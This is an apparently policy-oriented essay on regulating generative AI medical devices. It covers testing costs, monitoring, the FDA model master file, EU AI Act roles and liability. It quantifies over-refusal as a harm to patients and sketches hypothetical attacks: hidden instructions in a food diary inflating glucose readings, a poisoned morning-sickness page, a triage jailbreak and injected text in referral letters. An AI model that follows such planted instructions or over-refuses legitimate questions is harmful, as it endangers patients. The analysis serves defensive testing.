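| Attack success rate | 4% | 1% |
| Legitimate questions refused | 2% | 15% |
| Unsafe answers a month from attacks | 2 | 0.5 |
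| Refused patients' questions a month | 2,000 | 15,000 |

Version B looks four times as safe on the usual measure. Each month it prevents 1.5 unsafe answers but adds 13,000 refusals. If more than about one in 8,700 of those added refusals leads to harm as bad as an unsafe answer, Version B is the more dangerous product. A refusal could easily do that much harm if it kept a patient from finding out what to do about a missed insulin dose.

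The FDA's benchmark element S.2 would count over-refusal as a failure, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the risk assessment to weigh needless referrals as well as missed emergencies. Reporting both error rates for the same version would expose a product that avoids one kind of error simply by refusing or referring too often. A company still couldn't use those rates alone to decide which version to sell, because that depends on how often attacks happen, which nobody has measured.

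### Cost, delay and the missing threshold

Innolitics argues that the cost of premarket evidence can bankrupt a company before it reaches the market. It gives no figures, and it means premarket studies in general, which can include clinical trials. An adversarial robustness test needs no patients and should cost much less.

By a rough estimate, nearly all the cost of the referral-letter test would be for people's time. If the test produces 2,000 summaries at 5 cents each, computing would cost $100. If two testers work for three weeks and two clinicians spend three days each on grading, at an assumed $1,500 per person per day, the total would be about $54,000. Rerunning the same attacks on a later version would be cheap if a program could do most of the grading.

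The same sum is a greater burden for small companies than for large ones. It comes to $54 per hospital for a company that supplies 1,000 hospitals, and $5,400 per hospital for one that supplies ten. The objection that testing favours large firms is therefore correct, as it is for most fixed costs of regulation. Sharing attack tools and requiring less testing for lower-risk products would reduce the disadvantage but not remove it.

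Delay may matter more than the cost of testing. Three weeks of testing can run alongside other work, but if a reviewer rejects the test, the review can stop for months. For a small company, not knowing what the FDA will accept is a bigger risk than the test itself, so the FDA has reason to write down its expectations.

*ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ATA Action, the advocacy arm of the American Telemedicine Association, wants the FDA to compare a device with the care that patients would realistically get without it. In rural and poor areas, that may mean waiting several months or getting no care, so holding a device back could also harm patients.

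This comparison is right for ordinary errors and has some force for attacks too. A pregnant woman without a doctor might search the web and find the poisoned page about morning sickness herself. A chatbot that ignores the page nine times out of ten could be an improvement on that search. But nobody can know that rate without attacking the chatbot, so the argument supports a tolerant standard but does not remove the need for testing.

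Lenz complains that the discussion paper never explains how makers should arrive at acceptance criteria for products whose outputs vary, a question she thinks should come first. For open-ended answers, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. That comparison could work for forged medical notes, since testers could show doctors the same false discharge note and count how many believed it. It makes no sense for an instruction in invisible text, because no doctor would see it.

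Test and repair still needs a pass mark when the weakness is in a model, though penetration testers don't need one, because such a weakness is usually a matter of how often an attack works. If an attack worked on 3% of attempts before the repair and works on 0.4% afterwards, someone has to decide whether 0.4% is low enough to count as fixed.

The regulator could partly resolve this by matching the requirement to the severity of the possible harm. Where an unsafe output could kill, it could ask for a control outside the model, such as a dose limit in ordinary software, instead of debating the exact failure rate. For lesser harms, a documented reduction in unsafe outputs might be enough. Cases in between would still be difficult, but reviewers of conventional devices make similar judgements.

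### Monitoring in exchange for less evidence

The FDA's paper raises another possibility. The agency might accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if it could rely more on monitoring afterwards. Crowell & Moring list three components of such a programme:

- The maker repeats the benchmarks periodically and compares the results with thresholds set in advance.
- Clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs.
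- The maker watches for drift, a decline in performance as patients, data or parts of the model change.

Innolitics is the strongest supporter of the exchange and argued for it at an FDA advisory committee in November 2024. It says that monitoring examines the product patients are actually using, and that the company can pay for it out of revenue. Innolitics makes its money helping companies through FDA review, so it would like a lighter burden, but its first point is sound. The FDA has said that static benchmarks give a baseline and are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions, according to Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* (2025).

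Trading lighter review before release for monitoring afterward may be hard to carry out. Lenz says earlier FDA guidance already let postmarket data fill gaps in the evidence, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use that option. That guidance covered the PMA and De Novo pathways, while nearly all AI devices reach the market through 510(k). She adds that the new monitoring ideas may require powers the FDA doesn't have. Without them, a company could get the lighter review and then let its monitoring lapse.

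Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) recommends keeping an evaluation before deployment and also inspecting devices whose outputs raise objective concerns about consistency. A targeted attack might never trigger an inspection, because the device would behave consistently for everyone who wasn't targeted.

### Would monitoring notice a rare attack?

Monitoring plans for AI devices focus mostly on gradual change. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* gives shifts in input data and patient demographics as examples of what a maker should look for, but an attack can leave the data and the demographics almost unchanged.

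If the poisoned page described earlier makes one answer in 5,000 unsafe, a service with 100,000 conversations a month would give 20 unsafe answers a month.

A drift monitor might track the share of answers that recommend a herbal remedy. If that is normally 1%, or 1,000 answers a month, chance alone will often move the count by 30 either way, so 20 extra answers recommending one particular remedy to pregnant women won't stand out. A separate count of those answers might jump from zero to 20, but someone would have to think of tracking them first.

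Clinicians who review 500 random conversations have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of the 20. They would have to read about 15,000 for a 95% chance. They also have to recognise the problem, which is difficult if a summary has left out an allergy and they don't have the original letter to compare.

Repeated benchmarks that include attacks can show that an update has made the model easier to mislead, but not that anyone is misleading it.

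Monitoring would find more unsafe answers if software read every conversation. The FDA has asked whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this work. Suppose one catches 80% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. Clinicians would then review about 516 conversations, roughly as many as in the random sample, and find 16 of the 20 unsafe answers. These rates are hypothetical, and a model that checks for hostile text can miss it, as happened in Clusmann and colleagues' experiment, but a deliberate search still finds far more unsafe answers than random sampling.

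Monitoring after release works best when the people doing it have some idea of what to look for, and attacking the product before release is a good way to find out. If testers find that commercial web pages can change the product's advice about pregnancy, the company knows which conversations to watch. Monitoring is therefore not a substitute for attack testing, even if it can reasonably replace part of a clinical study.

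### What companies, clinicians and patients told the FDA

The FDA asked for comments twice, in 2025 about measuring AI devices in real use and in August 2026 about generative AI. MedTech Dive reports that the 2025 request drew more than 100 comments. Patients called for stronger reporting after sale, and medical groups said manufacturers should do the reporting. Device companies wanted the FDA to use its existing rules. AdvaMed, the main device lobby, was among the groups that considered existing postmarket controls sufficient, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*.

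AdvaMed had already taken a similar position on generative AI. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that AdvaMed thought the FDA's powers before and after sale were adequate, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways. CTA, a consumer technology trade group, conceded in a letter on generative AI that few established protocols existed for monitoring these tools once in use, but asked the FDA to avoid burdensome mandates.

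Hospitals were more open to accepting monitoring in exchange for easier clearance. 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight* reports that the American Hospital Association suggested detailed monitoring plans, with additional controls where appropriate, could streamline clearance.

These positions don't fit together well. If the FDA asked for less evidence before sale, as Innolitics wants, and added nothing afterwards, as AdvaMed wants, it would know less. Lighter review makes sense only if companies accept new monitoring duties in return.

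In comments on the 2026 paper, ATA Action supported change control plans and rules based on a product's function and risk. The Chamber of Commerce asked for tests of specific tasks instead of a general finding of "competency", and for standards written with industry and standards bodies. It also warned that sharp boundaries between risk categories would encourage companies to design around them. An attack-testing rule could have this effect if it covered only software that directs patients to act, since a maker might change "take two tablets" to "some people take two tablets" to avoid testing.

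The American Medical Association called for oversight based on risk. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that other provider groups focused on holding developers accountable for safety and performance.

At the 2024 committee meeting, a patient advocate named Cordovano cited a survey in which about 91% of patients wanted to know when AI played a part in decisions or communications about their care, MedTech Dive reported. She also wanted a structured way for patients to give feedback. Disclosure matters for detecting attacks too, because people can hardly report a manipulated answer if they don't know that a model wrote it.

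### A draft requirement, applied twice

A short requirement built on test and repair, with some disclosure, might read:

> Before releasing a product that gives health advice or treatment, or making any change that could alter its resistance to attack, the maker must list the outputs of each promoted health function that could seriously injure someone, and the ways an attacker could cause them. The maker must then have competent testers, free to adapt their methods, try to cause those outputs in the finished product. It must repair each weakness they find or limit its effects, attack the repair, and justify any remaining risk. Before release, it must also measure how often the same version refuses legitimate requests and publish a summary of what the testers covered and found, without working attacks. After release, it must look for the same attacks. Urgent security fixes may go out first,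 with testing to follow promptly.

It contains no pass mark, and its second clause leaves open whether the testers work for the maker.

#### An insulin-dosing assistant

An app like UpDoc, where fixed rules set the dose, has few dangerous outputs. The worst is a false glucose reading that leads to too much insulin.

Suppose the app can also import a food diary from another company's software. The testers hide an instruction in the diary to add 100 to every reading, so that the model records 170 when the patient says 70. The attack works in 12 of 600 attempts, or 2%.

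The app limits each dose change to 20%, but repeated changes can still add up to a large increase. When the testers continue for several simulated days, a dose of 20 units rises to 24, then 28.8, then nearly 35. Only the maximum dose in the doctor's plan limits the total increase, so the testers check that nothing in the conversation can change that maximum.

To repair the app, the company adds a screen, controlled by ordinary software, that displays the reading and asks the patient to confirm it. Patients can then catch a wrong number from the model before it reaches the dosing rules, but some will tap "yes" without looking, so the maximum dose still matters. The testers attack the new version, then describe 100 harmless symptoms to see how often the app locks unnecessarily. If the company later adds Spanish under its change control plan, it repeats the attacks in Spanish.

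For a single-purpose product, all of this takes a few weeks of work and ends with a fix that an engineer can verify.

#### A general chatbot

If a general chatbot's maker promotes health functions, such as explaining laboratory results and advising on emergencies, the draft would apply to those functions. Where the chatbot isn't a medical device, the draft would need a legal basis outside device law.

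The testers put up a page that recommends a herbal remedy for morning sickness and ask the chatbot about the subject in many ways. Say the chatbot follows the page 10% of the time. The company trains it to be wary of pages that sell things, and the rate falls to 2%. A tester then rewrites the page as a hospital leaflet, and the rate rises to 6%.

Here no dose limit can catch the model's errors, because the product is the text it writes. The company could restrict advice about drugs in pregnancy to a list of vetted sources. That would block most poisoned pages, but the chatbot would have less information for answering new or unusual questions. Small losses like this add up across many users. If each of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users asked one question a week, a refusal rate one percentage point higher would mean three million more refused questions each week.

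Updates are another difficulty, because human testers can't spend three weeks on every minor change to a chatbot. The company would probably run automated attacks on each update and bring in people only for major new models. Weaknesses that only people find would therefore sometimes reach the public between major models.

After testing, the company could honestly report how long testers spent trying to make two functions of one version fail in certain ways, and what happened. It could not honestly call the chatbot safe for health advice, though users might well take "tested" to mean that. The sixth premise is therefore convincing for the insulin app, where modest effort produces a lasting repair. It holds only in part for the chatbot. Testing can make particular attacks harder, and it is worth doing as long as the repairs don't turn away too many people with ordinary questions.

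## Who should have to do the testing

The draft requirement puts the duty to test on "the maker", but clinical AI often has more than one maker. A technology company trains a model, another company builds a medical product on it, and a hospital connects that product to its records. The argument depends on some party being able to attack the resulting system and act on what it finds, which is the last of its seven premises.

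### Four candidates

The testing could be done by the developer of the underlying model or by the sponsor, which builds the finished device and submits it to the regulator. It could also be done by the deployer, usually a hospital or clinic, which puts the device into use, or by an independent tester, which could be a private firm or a public body.

| Candidate | Can it see the model? | What can it fix? | Does it know the clinical setting? | How does it profit? |
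|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Yes, completely | The model itself | Barely | From every product built on the model |
| Sponsor | Usually only inputs and outputs | Instructions, filters, document sources, fixed rules | Yes, in general | From sales of the device |
| Deployer | Only through the device | Permissions, staffing, whether to use the device at all | Yes, in detail | From saved staff time |
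| Independent tester | As much as the others allow | Nothing | If it hires clinicians | From fees, or not at all if public |

It seems fair to ask a company that earns money from a product to pay for testing it, but that profit also gives the company a reason not to look too hard for problems.

The developer knows the model best and could run white-box attacks that nobody else can. But its tests would leave much of the device untested because, as the law firm WSGR points out, performance also depends on what the sponsor adds to the model.

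The sponsor knows those additions because it built them, but it may not attack them hard enough. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had done well in their own designers' tests, and people find it hard to think of attacks on their own work. That is a good reason to let outsiders attack the additions, though outsiders can't repair the flaws they find.

Hospitals vary a lot in their ability to test AI tools. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centres like hers scrutinise AI tools closely before relying on them. A small rural hospital is unlikely to employ anyone who has written a prompt injection. In a letter to the FDA, the American Hospital Association asked the agency to address "infrastructure barriers" to measuring and evaluating AI devices (AHA, 2025).

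### A triage assistant with three faults

Suppose a vendor sells emergency departments an assistant built on another company's model. A patient describes their symptoms on a tablet. The assistant asks questions, reads letters in the patient's file and suggests to the triage nurse how urgently a doctor should see the patient. The hospital decides which records the assistant can open.

The first fault is a jailbreak that works on the underlying model. A man waiting with back pain types in a trick he found online, and the assistant tells him he can safely double his opioid dose. The developer, the vendor or any competent outsider could find this weakness through testing, but only the developer can retrain the model. The vendor can limit the damage, for instance by letting the tablet display only approved questions instead of free text, but that wouldn't protect other products built on the same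 model.

The second is an injection through a retrieved document. A letter from an outside clinic contains hidden text telling the assistant to record chest pain as indigestion. The developer doesn't know that the vendor's product reads letters, so it would probably not test this. The vendor should find the problem, and can fix much of it by adding a rule in ordinary software that nothing in a letter may lower a patient's urgency. A model that was better at ignoring hidden instructions would also help, but the vendor doesn't have to wait for one to add the rule.

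The third fault is the hospital's. To save time during installation, its IT department gave the assistant an account that can open every patient's record, although it needed only the record of the patient at the tablet. The vendor's laboratory tests would miss this because the laboratory has different permissions. The hospital could find the fault by checking the account's permissions and correct it in an afternoon.

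| Fault | Who could find it | Who could fix it | Who could limit the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak of the underlying model | Developer, vendor, independent tester | Developer | Vendor, hospital |
| Injection through a letter | Vendor, independent tester | Vendor | Developer, hospital |
| Access to every record | Hospital, or a tester working in its live system | Hospital | Vendor, by refusing accounts with such wide access |

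The worst attack combines these faults, and the developer, the vendor and the hospital could all miss it even if each tested its own part conscientiously. The man with back pain could use the same jailbreak to ask what is wrong with the woman sitting next to him, and the assistant would be able to look it up. The developer would not find this problem, because its laboratory holds no patient records. The vendor would not find it either if its trial hospital had sensible permissions. The hospital might notice the wide access but know nothing about the jailbreak.

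Somebody therefore has to attack the product as installed. But if 100 hospitals each repeated the $54,000 test sketched earlier for the referral-letter assistant, they would spend $5.4 million, mostly on finding the same weaknesses. It would make more sense for the vendor to test once with deliberately bad permissions, find out how much harm they allow, and give each hospital a short list of settings to check before the assistant goes live.

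### Whom American law binds

Section 524B places security duties on whoever submits a device to the FDA, which for the triage assistant is the vendor. It places none on the model's developer or the hospital, and it doesn't apply to products that nobody submits, such as ChatGPT.

The gap in legal duties has little to do with each company's ability to secure its product. OpenAI trained the model behind ChatGPT, built the product and runs it, so it can see and fix nearly everything, but has no legal duty to secure the product. The triage vendor has that duty even though it can't inspect its product's most important component.

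Hospitals have some duties under other laws. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires them to assess risks to electronic patient records and control who can open them, so the third fault could put a hospital in violation of the rule. In January 2025 the health department proposed also requiring hospitals, and contractors that handle their records, to have a penetration test at least every 12 months. The American Medical Association (AMA) says a separate anti-discrimination rule already requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms, a requirement the AMA opposed. That rule is a precedent for putting duties on the people who use clinical software, although it concerns bias, not attacks.

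The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper would keep the main burden on the sponsor. Covington reads it as clearly making the device manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished device. The FDA is less settled about monitoring after sale. Arnold & Porter reports that the agency asks how to divide this work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and standards bodies.

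### How a model master file would work

A sponsor can hardly describe a model it knows little about. The FDA's proposed remedy is a Foundation Model Device Master File, a confidential document that a model's developer could choose to send to the agency. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes the arrangement, which would work roughly like this:

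1. The developer writes the file and sends it directly to the FDA. It could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures, its guardrails, its results on health benchmarks and the developer's commitments about updates.
2. The FDA stores the file without approving the model for any medical use.
3. The developer authorises a particular sponsor to refer to the file.
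4. The sponsor cites it in a submission, and the FDA's reviewers read it alongside the sponsor's own evidence.

The sponsor need never see the contents, and it still has to show that its own device is safe and effective.

The FDA has long used such files for ordinary devices. In an older guideline, it explains that they protect suppliers' trade secrets and save work when several products share a material or process, such as a sterilisation method. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, gave MedTech Dive the example of a company that makes gel capsules for drugs. The company may not want its customers to know the recipe, but the FDA needs to know what is in the capsule.

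The comparison works less well for safety than for secrecy. A capsule should behave in much the same way whichever powder a company puts in it, but the triage vendor's instructions and documents can change what the model does. Reviewers would learn about the model's general weaknesses from the file, but they would still need an adversarial test of the device itself.

Secrecy also creates a problem for testing, because the proposed file mainly helps the FDA's reviewer. Suppose the developer records in it that long role-playing conversations often defeat the model's limits. The reviewer would then know where to attack the triage assistant, but the vendor's testers wouldn't. The reviewer could ask the vendor to test long conversations without explaining why, but it would be much simpler for the developer to give its customers a confidential list of attacks known to work.

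The FDA may also leave a file unread for years. Covington (2025) notes that the agency ordinarily reviews the equivalent files for drugs only when reviewing an application that refers to them. If it treated model files the same way, a developer could submit a poor file and hear no objection until the first sponsor relied on it.

#### Why developers might not file

The FDA acknowledges the main difficulty, developers' "limited incentive to disclose," in the paper's Question 25, which Innolitics quotes. The same question asks for ways to make a voluntary file useful.

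The developer of a general-purpose model has little incentive to file. It earns money from programmers, banks, schools and millions of ordinary subscribers, and medical device makers may account for a tiny part of its revenue. It would have to write the file, keep it current and perhaps promise not to change the model without notice. The file would also record known weaknesses, and an injured patient's lawyers might later try to obtain it. If the developer doesn't file, the sponsor still carries the regulatory responsibility.

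Innolitics thinks competition could help, because device makers would prefer a developer whose model gets through FDA review more easily. I expect this to matter most when several models are about equally good and device makers can choose on other grounds. The FDA could strengthen the incentive by reviewing submissions faster when they cite a good file. It could do this through an existing programme, which Innolitics reports the FDA suggested in its own minutes as early as 2024 for a model built into another company's device.

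A vendor could avoid depending on the developer by using a model whose parameters anyone can download. It could then run white-box attacks and keep the same version as long as it liked. But it would have to fix the model itself, which a small company may not know how to do.

### Updates the sponsor did not choose

*FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) notes that the developer may change the underlying model, and that the FDA's quality rules for manufacturers don't handle this well. Lenz explains that under those rules a design change triggers verification after release, but a generative product may change continuously or drift without any distinct modification. If the developer replaces the model without notice, the vendor hasn't changed the design, so the rules may not trigger a new check.

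Even a developer that gives notice can leave a vendor without a model it can use. Suppose the developer announces that it will withdraw the current version in 60 days, and the vendor needs three weeks to attack the new version and fix the problems it finds. If the change also needs a new 510(k), and the FDA takes 85 days, as it did for UpDoc, the vendor can't sell the new version until day 106, which is 46 days after the old one is withdrawn.

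The vendor could avoid this by negotiating longer notice or by getting the FDA to agree to a change control plan that covers replacing the model. Hall Render also advises companies to check their contracts for audit rights and help with incidents, and to plan for a supplier's failure. A large device company can probably get such terms. A start-up that rents a model on standard terms has little bargaining power, and a voluntary master file would not change that unless the developer's update commitments were enforceable.

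Sponsors shouldn't want complete control over updates, though, because an urgent security fix can't wait 106 days. A good contract would let such fixes through at once and give the vendor a way to reverse one that makes triage worse.

### The European Union's chain of duties

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility by role in more detail than American device law does. The "provider" develops a system, or has someone develop it, and offers it under its own name. The "deployer" uses the system in its work.

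| Party in the triage example | Role under the AI Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model for companies that build on it, with adversarial testing for systemic risks if the model is large enough |
| Vendor | Provider of a high-risk system | Make the system resist attack, test it before release and keep technical documents |
| Hospital | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep logs it controls for at least six months, and report serious incidents |

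Article 53 of the EU AI Act is the closest European equivalent of the master file, with two useful differences: it is compulsory for most general-purpose models, and the documentation goes to the company that builds on the model. The documentation must enable that company to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. But the Act's minimum list of contents covers items such as architecture, licence and training data, not the results of attack tests, and developers may protect their trade secrets.

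Article 25 partly fills the remaining gap. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The triage vendor could use this to demand notice of updates. A legal right to an agreement is stronger than advice to negotiate one, although the Act leaves the terms to the parties.

A hospital can also become a provider, with all of a provider's duties. Under Article 25, this happens if it:

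- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although the parties may divide the duties differently by contract;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

The last case matters most for chatbots. If a hospital takes a general office assistant and instructs it to sort emergency patients by urgency, the hospital becomes the provider of a triage system. The original supplier must then give the hospital information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. Correcting the assistant's record permissions would not make the hospital a provider, but connecting a new source of documents might, if the supplier had not planned for it and the change affected compliance.

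This rule gives somebody a duty even when the vendor could reasonably say it never sold a medical product. That duty could also fall on a hospital that doesn't know how to meet it. Like Article 15, the duties for high-risk systems take effect on a delayed timetable, and the Commission's proposal for medical devices could remove many of them. A triage assistant might still be covered, because the Act lists emergency patient triage separately among high-risk uses.

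### What liability law adds

Liability law applies after an injury, but the prospect of paying damages can persuade a company to test beforehand. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the finished product, so both the model's developer and the triage vendor could have to pay.

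Under the directive, a court judging whether a product is defective considers relevant cybersecurity requirements, and an attacker's contribution to the injury doesn't reduce the company's liability to the victim. If the company broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, the court presumes the product defective. A binding duty to test could therefore help injured patients in court as well as prevent injuries. Companies generally have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, which is another reason to keep records of competent testing.

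American law is less uniform because most of it comes from the states. Federal law can also block a state claim, which is called pre-emption, and whether it does depends on how the device reached the market. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval blocks many claims about a device's safety. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims over a device that reached the market through 510(k). Since nearly all AI devices have used 510(k), their makers can expect less protection against such claims.

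Suing the model's developer would be harder. Under a common American rule, a component's supplier is liable if the component was defective or if the supplier substantially helped build it into the finished product. A lawyer might argue that a model which obeys any jailbreak is defective. The developer would reply that it sold a general tool and that the vendor chose to put it in an emergency department. Courts have not settled the question.

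Doctors and hospitals face claims too. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that using AI may become part of the standard of care, the level of skill against which courts judge a clinician. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* lists wrong output from the model and a clinician's failure to follow correct output among the possible errors. A triage nurse could be blamed for trusting the assistant when it is wrong or for ignoring it when it is right.

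Contracts can then shift the cost to another party. NSO's slides advise buyers to use their current market advantage to demand an indemnity (a promise to cover another party's legal losses), adequate insurance and information for monitoring. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* warns that AI vendors may resist broad indemnities. The cost may therefore fall on the party that negotiated badly, even if it could not have prevented the attack.

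Liability also gives vendors little incentive to test when attacks go undetected. Suppose attacks on the triage assistant cause $1 million worth of injury a year, and patients can trace only one dollar in 20 of it back to the product. The vendor then expects to pay $50,000 a year. If a $54,000 test would prevent a tenth of the harm, it would save patients $100,000 but save the vendor only $5,000. A vendor that considered only money would skip the test. It might also prefer not to have a written list of weaknesses on file if it is sued. Making the test compulsory would prevent vendors from skipping it for either reason.

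### What the organisations want

Vaidya reports that provider groups want developers held accountable, telling the FDA that the makers of the tools are best equipped to evaluate them. In the triage example, that is true for the jailbreak and the injection, but not for the permissions the hospital set.

In comments on the White House's AI action plan, the American Medical Association wrote that worries about liability make physicians hesitate to use AI. It wanted liability to be "appropriately apportioned" and physicians' liability for AI errors to be limited. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the association, told TechNation that putting all the liability on the end user "seems misguided", because someone else often develops, sells, implements or buys the tool.

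The association's later liability framework is more balanced than simply blaming the vendor. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses. Doctors have an obvious interest in paying less, but the principle behind the split is sound, since a triage nurse can't inspect or retrain a model.

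Hearing Review reports that the association's policy on explainable AI calls for third parties, not developers, to judge whether a tool's explanations are good enough. The policy doesn't concern adversarial attacks, but the case for independent evaluation is at least as strong for robustness testing.

Business groups have focused on who writes the test. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device manufacturers, foundation model providers and health systems, does not want the FDA to write the evaluation standards alone. It argues that without clear criteria, manufacturers may describe similar devices differently and reviewers may lack a common standard. It also wants the risk rating to reflect whether a qualified person reviews an output before anyone acts on it. This is reasonable, as long as that person has a real chance of spotting an attack. A nurse who sees "indigestion"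 on the screen and never opens the letter has no real chance of spotting one.

Device companies disagree about how much they need new rules. Sharif Vakili, UpDoc's chief executive, told MedTech Dive that FDA leadership matters most, because the alternatives are a patchwork of rules or hasty reactions to bad actors. Elad Walach, who runs the imaging company Aidoc, called specific guidance helpful but not critical. AdvaMed considers the FDA's existing powers adequate, but relying on them would in practice leave the testing with sponsors.

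Model developers show their views most clearly in their terms of use. OpenAI prohibits tailored medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement, which puts responsibility on the people who build on or use its models. The best argument for this is that a developer can't foresee every product, and would have to restrict its model severely if it had to answer for all of them. This argument works well for the hospital's permissions and fairly well for the vendor's letters. But it doesn't excuse the developer when a jailbreak works in every product, and it doesn't apply when the developer sells the health product itself.

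### Ways to divide the duty

| Division | How it would work | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor alone | The sponsor attacks the finished device and answers for the result | It can't see or retrain the model it depends on |
| Each party tests its own part | The developer tests the model, the sponsor the device and the hospital its settings | Attacks that combine faults fall between the tests |
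| Sponsor answers, outsider attacks | An accredited laboratory runs the test and the sponsor makes the repairs | Laboratories that depend on sponsors for business may go easy on them |
| Public tester | A government body attacks the product before release | It could become a bottleneck, and people may take a pass for an endorsement |

A sponsor can reasonably be held responsible for a model it can't redesign, just as a pump maker is responsible for the battery it buys. If the supplier won't fix a fault in the battery, the pump maker can add a safeguard or buy a different battery. The triage vendor has similar choices, and if neither a safeguard nor another model makes the assistant acceptably safe, the vendor shouldn't sell it.

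An outside tester would help most where an unsafe output could kill. WSGR reports that the FDA is asking whether qualified third parties could keep test data secret or carry out parts of the assessment. One possible model the agency mentions is its ASCA programme, under which accredited laboratories test devices against recognised standards. No such standard exists yet for prompt injection in medical devices, so an accreditation scheme would first need one. The regulator could reduce the laboratories' temptation to be lenient by assigning a laboratory to each sponsor or by repeating a sample of the tests.

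A public body would be the most independent tester but probably the least able to keep up with the number of devices. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested leading models before release, by agreement with their developers, but testing a handful of models is a much smaller job than testing the hundreds of AI devices that now reach the American market each year. The institute's attacks on a widely used model could still save many sponsors from repeating the same work, if the developer agreed to share the results.

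For devices submitted to regulators, the most workable arrangement is to keep the sponsor responsible for adversarial testing of the whole product and have outside testers attack its most dangerous functions. The model developer would have to tell the sponsor about known attacks on its model and give fair notice of updates, and the hospital would check its own settings before use. American regulators could achieve most of this through guidance and pressure on sponsors, but a binding duty on model developers would probably need a new statute.

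Responsibility for testing a consumer chatbot is easier to assign, because the company that trained the model often runs the product as well. It can commission the test and fix the problems, with outside clinicians supplying the medical knowledge it lacks. The seventh premise is therefore true for both kinds of product, at least as a claim about who is able to test. But no American law specifically requires the company to test a chatbot that nobody submits to a regulator.
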